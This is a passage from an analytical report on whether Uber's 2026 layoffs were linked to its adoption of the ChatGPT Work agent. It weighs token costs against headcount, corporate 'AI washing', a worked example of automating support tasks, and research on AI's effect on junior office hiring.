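A company can also cut jobs because it thinks an agent will soon do the work. Evidence of this would be a staffing plan that assumes the agent will save a certain amount of time, or an instruction to leave a post empty until the agent arrives. No such document is public. Yethadka's message comes closest, since it presents a smaller and simpler department as a condition for using AI well.

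The September cuts fit this explanation to some extent. An agent that collects updates from Slack and drafts a weekly status report does part of a coordinator's job, and Uber removed coordinators. Its managers probably also knew in early September that a wide rollout was coming, because the contract and integration would take time to prepare. But they had another reason for the cuts, since employees had complained in surveys that they spent too much time "aligning" with other teams. A company can reduce that time by holding fewer meetings, which requires no software.

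Cutting jobs in advance is risky. Meta eliminated 10% of its staff in 2026 and moved 7,000 others, including former managers, to a new team focused on AI. It has since asked some of those former managers to manage again, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If Uber advertises for coordinators next year, it will have misjudged either the agent or the new structure, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

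### Do the savings pay for AI?

This link has the best support, at least for hiring, because Uber has said that it weighs people against AI in its budget. Besides the statements on the May call, IET's *Uber reconsiders AI usage as cost of tokens mount* reports that Macdonald, the chief operating officer, expected Uber's engineering organisation to start comparing the cost of tokens with the cost of headcount and "making trades on that".

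The September cuts are much too large for ChatGPT Work to explain them in this way. Suppose an average job costs Uber $150,000 a year, including benefits and office space:

3,300 × $150,000 = $495 million a year

In the hypothetical cost example with 20% heavy users, the agent costs $14.7 million a year, the same as 98 jobs. Even if all the heavy users switched to the most expensive model, the agent would cost $78.8 million a year, the same as only 525 jobs.

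At the Goldman Sachs conference, Khosrowshahi listed lower prices, better selection and growth as other uses for the money. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*, mentions the savings alongside the $10 billion that Uber expects to commit to self-driving cars. The salary savings could still pay for tokens, but only Uber's internal budgets could show whether somebody approved the AI spending on condition that the jobs were cut.

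### More work for those who stayed

If 10% of a company's staff leave and the amount of work stays the same, everyone else has 11% more to do (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11), or about four and a half extra hours in a 40-hour week. Uber would say that removing approvals and duplicate teams also eliminated much of the work, and it probably did eliminate some. But Uber's business is growing by about a fifth a year, and managers who used to supervise two people now have more reports to read.

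Employees may therefore use the agent to cope with having fewer colleagues, whatever Uber intended. If so, teams that lost many people should use it more than similar teams that lost few, and their overtime should rise less than it would without the agent. Uber has the data to check this but has not published it.

The cuts could also slow the rollout by making employees reluctant to save their best procedures as skills. An accountant who does so makes it easier for Uber to manage without her, and since September she has had reason to worry about that. Uber could promise that no team will lose a post because of a skill it contributed, but it has not announced such a promise.

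### Could the two be unrelated?

The main argument against a connection is that other explanations fit the cuts well. Uber described the September changes in terms of its organisational structure, with figures for layers and small teams. It is also preparing for a robotaxi business. Sriram's *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* quotes an analyst at Cambiar Investors, an Uber shareholder, who said robotaxis need "a different type of employee" from a service built around human drivers. Uber has also made deep cuts before that did not involve AI agents, most notably in May 2020, when it cut 6,700 jobs after demand for rides collapsed in the pandemic.

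A list of the lost jobs by function would make the cause of the cuts much clearer, but Uber has not published one. The reorganisation would explain the cuts if most of the jobs belonged to managers of tiny teams, whereas AI would be a more likely cause if many belonged to analysts who compiled reports. In Uber's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) from 4 November, neither the executives nor the analysts mention the job cuts.

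Khosrowshahi announced on that call that Hazelbaker, who led the June cuts, was leaving for OpenAI. OpenAI had announced the rollout 13 days earlier. Nothing public connects her with the contract, though the timing and her role in the cuts may look suspicious. She spent most of her ten years at Uber on communications, policy and marketing, which OpenAI also needs.

The job cuts probably had little to do with ChatGPT Work in particular, but "unrelated" is still too strong for AI as a whole. Within a few months, the same executives decided to spend more on AI, hire fewer people and cut a tenth of the staff, and they had told investors that the AI spending and reduced hiring were linked.

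### "AI washing" and the opposite suspicion

People often doubt companies that blame AI for job cuts. Critics accuse such companies of "AI washing", or attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway, because efficiency through technology sounds better than weak sales or past overhiring. *Uber Cut 23% of Its HR Staff* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Deutsche Bank analysts predicted in January 2026 that AI washing would be a significant feature of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also acknowledged the practice. His view deserves some weight because his company gains when employers believe that AI can do people's jobs, though he also has an interest in avoiding blame for layoffs.

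Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks some firms merely hope that AI will cover the work of the people they have dismissed, a hope that may be sincere but mistaken. *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Team as AI Reshapes CX Operations* (Cole, 2026) reports that analysts at two research companies are also doubtful. Kathy Ross of Gartner finds the story behind supposedly AI-driven cuts "more nuanced", and Kate Leggett of Forrester suggests that companies may be using AI to move spending from staff to infrastructure.

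Investors can give firms a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped about 24% when it cut 40% of its workforce and cited AI. Uber's shares rose nearly 2% in September when it cut jobs without mentioning AI. The two cuts differ too much in size for a fair comparison, but Block's gain could still tempt other executives to overstate AI's role.

IBTimes UK raises the opposite suspicion about Uber's denial in June, that firms avoid naming AI when it did play a part in job cuts. It points out that the cuts came soon after Uber had used up its AI budget. This argument is weak because engineers had spent that budget on programming tools, and cutting fewer than 340 jobs in human resources would have been an unlikely way to recover the money.

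It is more reasonable to suspect companies in general of hiding AI's role in layoffs than to suspect Uber of it in this case. A company that wants its staff to adopt an agent has good reason not to tell them that agents led to their colleagues' layoffs, and it may also fear angering customers or politicians. Amazon attributed its large layoffs to management layers and bureaucracy, much as Uber did in September, while Oracle said in a filing to the US securities regulator that its use of AI had led to workforce reductions, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber's AI Push Triggers Second Round of Layoffs in Just Two Months* (2026). A filing is better evidence than a press statement because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a filing.

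Both suspicions could apply to Uber. It mentioned AI in July, although its memo described AI as still to come. It left AI out in September, shortly before its chief executive praised AI for improving productivity. The stated reasons therefore don't reliably show how much AI mattered in either case.

### Automating tasks and removing jobs

An agent automates tasks, and most jobs involve many tasks. For example, a hypothetical customer support team of 100 people, each working 40 hours a week, works 4,000 hours in total. The team spends 1,600 hours on simple refunds and the rest on disputed charges, accidents, locked accounts and other matters that need judgement.

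An AI agent takes over 60% of the work on refunds, which saves 960 hours a week. Checking its decisions and calming customers whose refunds it got wrong takes 160 hours, so the net saving is 800 hours, equal to 20 full-time jobs. Nobody on the team worked only on refunds, so the saving is spread across the team at eight hours per person. Whether any jobs are cut depends on what a manager decides to do with that time.

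Suppose the company also grows, and enquiries of every kind rise by 20%:

| | Hours needed per week | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today, without the agent | 4,000 | 100 |
| After growth, without the agent | 4,800 | 120 |
| After growth, with the agent | 3,840 | 96 |

The company needs four fewer people than it has today, and ordinary resignations would reduce the staff by that many within months. It could truthfully say that it laid nobody off because of AI. But it needs 24 fewer people than it would have needed without the agent, and most of the effect falls on applicants who never get an interview. The manager could instead dismiss 20 people on the first day and leave the rest to struggle as enquiries rise, or keep all 100 and answer the difficult cases faster.

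Uber is growing at about this rate, so its hiring slowdown may well tell more about the effect of AI than its layoffs do.

### Research on AI and office employment

The simplest count uses employers' own explanations. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, estimated by early June that companies had attributed nearly 88,000 of the job cuts announced in 2026 to AI. That was about 22% of the total, so the total was around 400,000. The count has all the problems of relying on stated reasons. It also covers only announced cuts, and American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without an announcement. The 88,000 cuts equal about 1% of the layoffs and discharges in five such months.

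Job vacancies provide evidence that does not depend on what employers say. Goldman Sachs reported in August 2026 that job openings had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to automation by AI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Uber Cutting 10% of Staff to Shift Spending to Robotaxis* (2026). The relationship was stronger in Germany, Australia and the United States. The bank concluded that generative AI may have led companies to reconsider their hiring plans. The starting date does not fit that conclusion well, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, when interest rates were already rising and technology companies were recovering from a hiring spree.

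*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known study of young workers. It uses records covering millions of employees from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. Employment did not fall similarly among older workers in the exposed occupations. The study compares workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company cannot explain the result. A correction after the hiring spree might still explain part of it, if firms had hired too many junior programmers in particular.

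Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used online career profiles to follow 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for people to introduce it. Junior employment at these adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the hypothetical support team, the fall came mainly from slower hiring, not from more dismissals.

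Broader measures showed a much smaller effect. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion. These results are compatible with the losses among the young, because people in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. All four studies use data that predate office agents like ChatGPT Work, so they may understate later effects. Forrester expects a much larger effect and says AI could halve the customer service workforce by 2030, but nobody can test that forecast yet.

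Uber's September cuts don't match the pattern in this research because they fell heavily on managers and coordinators, who tend to be older and more senior. If ChatGPT Work reduces employment at Uber, the research suggests that graduates applying for junior analyst or customer support jobs will be affected first. Uber does not publish how many graduates it hires for these jobs.
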